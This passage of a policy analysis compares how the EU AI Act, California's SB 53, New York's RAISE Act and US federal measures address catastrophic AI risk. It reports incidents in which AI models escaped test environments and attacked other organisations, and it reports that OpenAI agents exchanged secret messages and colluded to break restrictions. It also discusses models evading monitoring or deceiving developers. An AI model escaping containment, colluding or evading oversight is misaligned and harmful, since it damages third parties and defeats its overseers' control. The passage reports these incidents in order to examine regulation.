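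Huxiu points out that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a series of crimes. But hacking laws generally require intent, and it is hard to show that a company intended a break-in it was trying to prevent. Hugging Face didn't publicly pursue OpenAI and instead worked with it to repair the damage. That was a reasonable choice for Hugging Face, but it means no court will decide whether OpenAI was careful enough.

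Liability would do more to prevent breaches like this one than to prevent a catastrophe. A company that expects to pay for every break-in has a reason to build better test environments, which would also help contain a more dangerous model. But no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make it take all of that risk into account. Mandatory insurance would help only up to the policy's limit.

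### Foreign and military AI

A foreign company can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market, and Weil advises American developers who want to do this to write contracts that exclude use in the EU. Keeping a model out of Europe protects Europeans from a faulty product but not from a catastrophe, because a pathogen made with a model available only in Asia or America would still reach Europe.

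The Act also exempts AI systems that are solely for military, defense or national security purposes. National security practitioners ranked misuse by adversaries as the highest threat, and some of the most dangerous uses of AI may be in weapons programs, which the Act doesn't cover. The word "solely" limits the exemption, so a company can't avoid the rules for a commercial chatbot by also selling it to an army.

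Lawmakers had good reasons for both limits. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and no European law could bind the Chinese or American military. Only an international agreement could, and several governments have made proposals. Finland and Norway want an international body to monitor AI. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, which the open letter asks the EU to support. Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

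A monitoring body could warn governments about a dangerous project, but it would need countries to let it see what they and their companies were doing. The countries most worried about falling behind would have the strongest reasons to refuse.

### The case that the rules go too far

According to AI Frontiers, 46 technology chief executives asked in 2025 for a two-year pause on the obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission began applying the obligations that August anyway.

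One objection to the rules is that they make companies guard against something that may never happen. Nobody has seen a lasting loss of control over AI, and most of the security practitioners surveyed in 2026 thought extinction from AI very unlikely. Supporters reply that even a small chance of an enormous loss justifies some effort to prevent it. For example, a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives.

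Skeptics can fairly object that the one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, and that anyone can justify almost any rule with a made-up probability and a large enough disaster. This is a strong argument against using such a calculation to ban a technology, but a weaker one against the Act, which mostly makes companies look for dangers and act on what they find. If the fear is misplaced, the companies will have spent money on tests that found little.

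That cost is a bigger burden for smaller companies. If the safety duties cost €5 million a year, they would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns €10 billion, but 5% for one that earns €100 million. The duties are the same for American and European companies, but the largest developers are American, so a European company trying to catch up could carry the heavier burden. European businesses that only use AI could also lose if American developers delay releasing their models in Europe or follow Weil's advice and exclude Europe from their contracts.

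But very few companies have these duties, and a European start-up that builds on someone else's model would rarely be one of them. It may even benefit, because the model's developer has to do the safety tests that the start-up couldn't afford. The open letter's signers also argue that stronger enforcement would help European companies, although they want it for other reasons.

The July breach, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked another company, weakens the charge that some of the dangers are speculative. It is little evidence about whether AI will end humanity. Skeptics can also reply that it was a security failure that ordinary security rules can deal with. But a narrower law that covered cyberattacks and not loss of control would have missed part of what went wrong, because the attack began when the models did something their developer had not intended and failed to prevent.

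## Is the Act being enforced against catastrophic risk?

The European Commission has started to enforce the rules for the most capable models, but so far it has only requested information. It gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests three weeks later. As of December 6, there was no public record of formal proceedings or a fine under these rules. Some of the requests concern loss of control, but nothing published shows that the requests have made any model safer.

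### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, which acts for the Commission, has four main powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the article of the Act that grants each one.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | The company's answers are insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
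| 93 | Request safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Before requesting measures against a systemic risk, the office must evaluate the model and find a serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the company | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and a company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In practice, companies seem to get a second chance. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

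The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which would be 30% of a year's sales for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million.

A fine also deters a company less if the company thinks it is unlikely to be fined. If the €20 billion company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum, its expected loss is €60 million. It may well think the chance is lower until the Commission has fined somebody.

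Losing access to the European market could cost far more. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers this one of the Act's strongest tools, but he says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that a company could claim to have shut down the model and switched to a different one. Banning one model does little if its replacement was tested just as carelessly.

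### From the first requests to December

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative with companies until then. He reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

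In this first round, the Commission sent more than 30 companies requests about copyright and the data they had used for training. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Euractiv that only some developers of the most advanced models had received the questions about safety. She said the Commission had left out others because it had already been in close contact with them for months.

The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Constantin reports that Virkkunen added in October that the Commission was also asking whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. That question and the one about theft by an AI are directly about loss of control.

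The AI Office also has three channels for information from outside the companies' management. Anyone can complain about a suspected violation. Businesses that build on a model can report that its provider isn't meeting its duties, for example on cybersecurity. Whistleblowers who work with AI providers can use a confidential tool.

Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on October 12 that Virkkunen had confirmed requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model had broken into three other organizations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin.

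The Commission then asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk described these questions in late November, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, but other coverage dates the requests about the breaches to October. The Commission may have asked twice, or the reports may describe the same letters.

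Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Bloomberg's sources said a case could rest on the claim that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The companies would probably answer that the Act exempts testing before release. They might also have a defense based on timing, because both disclosed their breaches before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to issue fines for breaking duties that had already applied for a year. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company's risk assessment was still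 inadequate after that date.

The reported plans concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. But according to Soares, Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing passwords and other credentials that it treated as part of the test. If the Commission pursues OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, it will have to explain why, perhaps by pointing to differences in what each did to prevent such breaches.

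### A request is not a safer model

Suppose the AI Office asks a company whether its test environment can contain a model. The company replies that it has rebuilt the environment and attaches the design. The office now knows more, but the danger has fallen only if the new environment contains the model better than the old one did.

Somebody would have to test whether the new environment contains models better than the old one. Suppose a model escaped in 4 of 200 tests in the old environment and in none of 200 in the new one. Even if the new environment were no better and the four escapes were scattered at random over the 400 tests, all four would fall in the old environment's 200 tests about one time in sixteen. The office would want more tests before it relied on the result, using a model at least as capable as the one that escaped.

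Virkkunen's questions could still reduce risk before anyone runs such a test. A company that has to describe its defenses to a regulator may notice a weakness and fix it, and the public wouldn't hear about it because much of this correspondence is confidential. But OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to improve their testing after the breaches, whether or not the Commission wrote to them. Even if their next tests go well, it will be hard to tell how much the Act helped.

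Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute calls the requests "a necessary first step" but says they aren't enough to enforce the Act. Pandit suggests that regulators also check whether companies are keeping their Code of Practice commitments, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Pandit also suggests that regulators clarify what safety measures they might require, which could include limiting a model's internet access until the company fixes a problem.

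OpenAI's models were already in a restricted environment before the July breach. They reached the internet through a flaw in another company's software that its maker didn't know about, according to Stan. An order to keep models offline would therefore have added little unless officials also made sure the restrictions worked. So evaluations matter more than documents for this kind of risk, and the Commission has not announced any.

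### Forty people

Few people at the AI Office work on these dangers. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The evaluation unit had a similar number, 36, when enforcement began.

The Associated Press reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). If all of them had joined the safety unit, it would have had more than 70 people, but the New York Times still reported about 40 in late September. The new staff may have gone to other units or not yet started, or the 38 may be roughly the same people counted differently.

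The experts who led the drafting of the Code expected 5 to 15 companies to have the heaviest duties. Forty people would then be about three to eight officials per company to read its risk reports, follow up on incidents and evaluate its models. That is probably enough to read the documents carefully, but very few to repeat a company's tests. Each of these companies can also hire many more specialists than the office has, at salaries the Commission would struggle to match.

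The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the office's parent department in the Commission, including that department's own cybersecurity unit. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can hire independent experts to carry out evaluations.

Its largest source of expertise is the Scientific Panel, which the Commission appointed in June 2026. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and most of them work at universities. They serve for two years and declare their interests publicly.

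The panel can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model by a simple majority vote. An alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request safety measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It can also lead the Commission to designate a model below the compute threshold, so the panel is an important safeguard against capable models trained with little compute.

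But the panel has to find out about a danger before it can warn anyone. It can ask for information about a model if at least a third of its 60 members agree. These experts have other jobs, and national authorities can call on them too, under the rules that set up the panel (EUR-Lex). They can advise the AI Office on what to look for, but they can't replace full-time investigative staff.

On October 9, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. These subjects are much closer to people's fears of catastrophe than anything in the Commission's original draft of the Act. The meeting shows that the Commission takes them seriously enough to ask for advice, but not how it will use the advice.

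The number of staff would matter less if the office could easily see what companies are doing. Before August, it had to rely on what they chose to share. Anthropic, for example, offered the cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model but could have refused. Virkkunen said access would become mandatory where necessary once the powers took effect.

Officials have a legal right to information, but they can't request records of an incident they don't know about. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't file a report on the RubyGems incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with a service that distributes software. Soares treats the report as legally required, though the law isn't entirely clear on this. The whistleblower tool may help officials learn of such incidents, but only if employees know about it and trust it.

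The AI Office will soon police some finished AI systems as well as models. The procedures for this were still in draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute commented on them in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. If the office doesn't grow, cases about chatbots and deepfakes could take staff time away from cases about systemic risk.

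### The dispute in Brussels

Two prominent members of the European Parliament want the Commission to do more, for somewhat different reasons. Axel Voss, a German conservative, says that the Commission's working methods don't suit a technology that changes so quickly, and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes these remarks, which he made on a POLITICO podcast. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, wants stricter enforcement, so it has a reason to feature such criticism. Still, Voss is an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and belongs to the same German party, which makes it harder to dismiss him as a political opponent.

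Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thinks the law is strong enough but the will to use it is lacking. He told Soares that the AI Office can already access models, run its own evaluations, and restrict or recall dangerous models on the European market. In his view, it needs "political backing, resources, and technical expertise" from the Commission.

According to 高, Benifei also complained in the summer that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the attack, but his complaint is fair if the blog post came first. Either way, the office depended on OpenAI to report the attack.

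Virkkunen says enforcement has begun. In a speech in Dublin on October 14, she said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would take all necessary steps to make companies follow the rules (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesperson had said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

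The Commission's pace has some justification. It sent its first requests only 22 days after it gained its powers, in August, when much of Brussels is on vacation. Any fine also has to hold up in court, and if the Commission moved too fast and lost its first case, other companies would fear it less than they do now.

Voss's complaint about speed is still hard to answer. If proceedings open in December, they will start more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and a decision would take longer. Companies can replace their best models in that time. A slow investigation can lead to a penalty for poor precautions and perhaps make the company more careful, but it can't contain a model that is already escaping.

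Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. "Everything in place" is therefore also too strong, and the extra staff and political support Benifei wants wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Virkkunen doesn't seem to regard extinction as the reason to enforce the Act. According to Inside IT, she said that companies' warnings about extinction could be part of their marketing, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. She thinks today's risks are mainly in cybersecurity, and that more serious ones, such as biological weapons or terrorists getting hold of powerful models, may come later.

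Both of her examples of future danger involve people misusing AI, which could worry someone who fears loss of control. But the July breach was both a cyberattack and a failure to control a model, so even an official who cares only about cybersecurity would have reason to investigate it. That official would have less reason to investigate a model that quietly evaded monitoring and attacked nobody. The Commission has asked whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that it is looking at that danger too.

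Von der Leyen has said she will bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. But according to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarizes, she and her commissioners hadn't decided by late September whether to regulate more strictly, partly because doing so could hurt Europe if other countries didn't follow.

Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic would force the Commission to take a position on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. If the Commission then fined a company, the company could appeal to the EU's courts. An appeal could take years, but the ruling would be the first authoritative answer.

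## Do American laws and bills come closer?

California law explicitly covers models that companies use only internally, which brings it closer than the EU AI Act to what people who fear catastrophe want. In most other respects, American law does less than the Act. California and New York make companies publish safety plans and report some failures, but neither state requires outside testing, and California's fines are tiny relative to the size of the companies. Congress has not passed any law on catastrophic AI risk, including a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to halt AI development. In June 2026, however, the Trump administration used trade rules to force two leading models off the market within about a day.

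### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's online archive of AI laws has the full text, under the title *California SB 53* (2025).

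The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
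- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition itself therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, whereas the EU AI Act mentions control only in a recital and leaves the details to a voluntary code. Its threshold of 50 people is also much lower than the one used in the 2026 survey of national security practitioners, who estimated the risk of a catastrophe that would kill more than 10 million.

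The law excludes information that people could find in "a substantially similar form" without using a model like this, an exception that could matter for biological weapons. A model might collect steps from 40 scientific papers and turn them into a clear plan for making a pathogen. Its developer could argue that all the information was already public, while the state could argue that no one had published the plan itself.

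A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators contributed. It can black out trade secrets and security details. Under the European Code of Practice, companies send the AI Office an unredacted framework. California's rules give the public more to read, but the state government doesn't automatically see what the company removed.

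California requires companies to follow their own frameworks, but it doesn't set a limit on risk or prescribe any tests. The attorney general can seek a fine if a company doesn't follow its framework. This gives the company's promises legal force, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little. A developer that pledges to stop training after a particular test result can be fined for continuing, so a vague pledge to "consider appropriate steps" is safer for the company.

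### Internal use and incident reports

The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law therefore covers a model that does AI research inside a company, if the model is above the threshold. In Europe, coverage would depend on whether the model counts as "on the market". But the company still decides what to assess, and the law gives the office no power to stop the model.

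A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of these incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European Code has no fixed deadline for reporting near misses like this.

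California probably did not require a report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The only other ground for requiring a report is the rule on deception, which exempts behavior during a test designed to produce it. That exemption might not apply, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive the company. But the state would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that this made a catastrophe more likely. A simpler rule, such as a duty to report any escape from a test environment, would have avoided these questions.

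The law allows fines only against large developers, up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a European maximum of 3%. Embarrassment may deter such a company more than the fine, particularly because the law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover warnings on social media, such as Jacob Coxon's. Employees in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

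### Does the 10^26 threshold miss leading models?

SB 53 probably misses some models. Kaplan's figure of fewer than 10^26 operations applies to most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, but whether the law covers them depends partly on what the figure includes.

The California law counts the operations used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage alone reaches the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered. If Kaplan's figure includes every stage, most of the year's Claude models are below the threshold. If it includes only pretraining, some of them could be above it.

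The two laws also count computation differently. The EU includes computation used to generate artificial training data, but SB 53 doesn't mention it. A developer that relies heavily on such data could therefore have a lower total under SB 53 than under the EU law.

A company becomes a frontier developer if even one of its models is above 10^26, and Kaplan said "most", not all. The company's smaller models are still exempt from the duties to publish risk assessments and report incidents, which apply only to frontier models. The law merely encourages companies to report incidents involving other models. Its whistleblower protections are broader and apply to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes.

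California's lawmakers expected part of this problem. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. But they don't seem to have expected frontier models to need so little compute. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The legislature could, for example, make the law cover the most capable models of every company above the revenue threshold, however much compute they took. The state would then have to decide how to measure capability, which is harder before training has finished.

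### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's.

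New York's law has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's, so neither covers a leading model that falls below the compute threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes two differences in coverage. New York exempts academic institutions, and its law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The second limit probably matters little, since few companies would refuse to serve New York.

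New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety protocols, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A company covered by both laws will probably work to the shorter deadline. Before developing or deploying a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement identifying itself and, if it is privately held, its owners. It must also pay a share of the state's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

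New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. Pozza and colleagues point out that this office can write rules, which may be the most important difference from California's law. If companies publish vague plans, New York might be able to require more detail without passing a new law. The law firm Davis Polk adds that the office shares enforcement with the state attorney general.

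New York's lawmakers weakened the RAISE Act to get the governor's signature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law drops the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included. The final law also lowers the fines. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The loss of audits matters most for catastrophic risk, because a state office that receives only a company's own account of its tests has little way to find out what the company missed.

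### Voluntary early access

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary system for models that are good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defenses early.

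The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. The government had reportedly considered 90 days of access but shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Early access makes sense as a defense against hackers, since a bank can fix a flaw before criminals have a tool that finds it. It does much less about other dangers. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify, and neither would one that evaded its developer's monitoring. The order also lets developers refuse to take part without penalty.

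### The June withdrawal

But ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

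The government didn't publish the letter or its reasons at the time. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways around the models' safeguards against misuse, and called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* identifies a 2018 export control law as the likely legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips to China, but never one this broad.

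The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. In late June, the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, after Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30, the department lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

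*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls this arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. As of October 13, the administration still hadn't published the framework that the June order called for, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it did, it could bar a company from giving the EU's AI Office access that European law requires.

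The June letter took effect far faster than any action the European Commission can take, since the Commission must evaluate a model before it can request safety measures against a systemic risk. But the letter restricted who could use the models without making them less dangerous, and Anthropic's American staff could still use them and train their successors. Chatham House similarly argues that restrictions just before release don't slow development, and adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about the risks.

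Secrecy is another weakness, because a company that doesn't know why the government restricted a model can't tell which precautions would keep the next one on sale. The Department of War had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Just Security notes speculation that the administration was singling the company out. Published criteria would make it easier to check whether that was true.

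### Efforts to override state laws

Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025 to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The next month, Trump signed an executive order against such laws. It relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). But Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it.

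The most detailed attempt came on June 4, 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill. It would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

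For people who fear catastrophe, the draft isn't obviously worse than the laws it would block. Neither California nor New York requires audits, and an auditor who visits twice a year might find a danger that a company left out of its published plan. But if the audits were weak, the states would no longer have the power to respond, and California might stop receiving summaries of the risks from internal use in any case. Whether the exchange is good depends mostly on what the auditors could see and what would happen after a bad audit.

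### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it later that month. It would permanently ban superintelligence, but it defines the term more broadly than usual. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that was only as good as people at many tasks could therefore count. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

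The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one listed trait, and the ban explicitly covers internal deployment.

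Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). The department would monitor leading models from development onward and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

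The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president. A president who opposed regulation could end it quickly by approving weak rules, while one who wanted a longer pause could spend years writing the rules.

### The case for the bill

The sponsors' best argument is that AI companies have already accepted that they may need to stop. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The companies could reply that their models haven't reached that point. But each company judges that for itself while its competitors keep building, so a law that stopped all of them at once would make it easier for any of them to keep its word.

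The sponsors also point to recent failures. They say more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They quote only a few of the most alarming messages, which are weak evidence of what most of the agents were doing. The delay is better evidence for their case, because a company can't shut down a system that it doesn't know has escaped.

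If loss of control could be permanent, a law that applied only after the harm occurred would come too late. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill.

### Objections

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that is already in use. The sponsors wrote in their announcement that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both traits the bill lists. By their account, companies would break the law just by possessing their current models. Supporters could accept that, but banning existing models is a much bigger step than pausing work on new ones. A ban would also take hacking tools away from defenders, whom Trump's order is meant to give early access.

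The phrase "could lead to" makes the problem worse, because better memory or longer planning could also lead toward superintelligence. Lawmakers could fix some of this by replacing the general phrase with measurable limits. But nobody has reliable tests for many of these abilities, a difficulty European regulators also face.

A related difficulty with enforcement is that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a company might break the law before knowing that it had. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, according to Reason. A prosecutor might therefore argue that anyone who trained a much larger model knew it could develop a banned trait. That would deter companies from large training runs, as the sponsors presumably intend, but it could also deter researchers from testing models and recording what they find.

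There would also be more companies to watch as the compute needed for a given ability fell, because many more could afford to build a banned system. Some of them would be outside the United States.

*Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about an earlier Sanders proposal to halt data center construction, argued that China isn't slowing down. The same objection applies to this bill. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones didn't, the United States could lose its lead without making superintelligence much less likely.

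The bill addresses this objection by making it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Export controls could slow Chinese companies but wouldn't stop them, and an agreement would need a way to verify each side's compliance. Still, an American lead does little to prevent loss of control, so the objection is much stronger against a long pause by the United States alone than against one that begins when China agrees to the same limits.

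### Narrower bills

In November 2026, Casar suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win some Republican support. The day before he posted "Ban RSI", the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

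A narrower ban would target the stage at which people might lose control of AI development, without restricting ordinary chatbots. But it would need to define recursive self-improvement, which the existing bill mentions only once and doesn't define, according to Reason. Programmers already use AI to fix bugs when they build AI systems, so lawmakers would have to decide how much of the work AI may do. Kaplan's proposal to measure AI's share of AI research could give them a starting point, though the companies would hold much of the evidence.

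Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed mandatory testing instead. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to a program in the Department of Energy before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is closer to the approval that many worried people want, and it wouldn't require Congress to define superintelligence first. But a test before sale would come too late if a model escaped during development.

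### The measures compared

The table includes the European Code of Practice where it adds to the EU AI Act. The federal column combines the June 2026 executive order with the export controls on Anthropic.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal actions | Superintelligence bill (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | General-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Models with advanced hacking abilities; two Anthropic models under export controls | Superintelligence, systems with a precursor trait, and other advanced AI during the pause |
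| Loss of control | Signatories of the Code must examine it | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Some key definitions match California's | Not a stated concern of the order | The main target |
| Internal deployment | Partly covered; lawyers disagree about research models | Covered, with regular summaries to the state | Developers must file a statement before developing a model in the state | Export controls applied to Anthropic's foreign staff | Covered by the ban |
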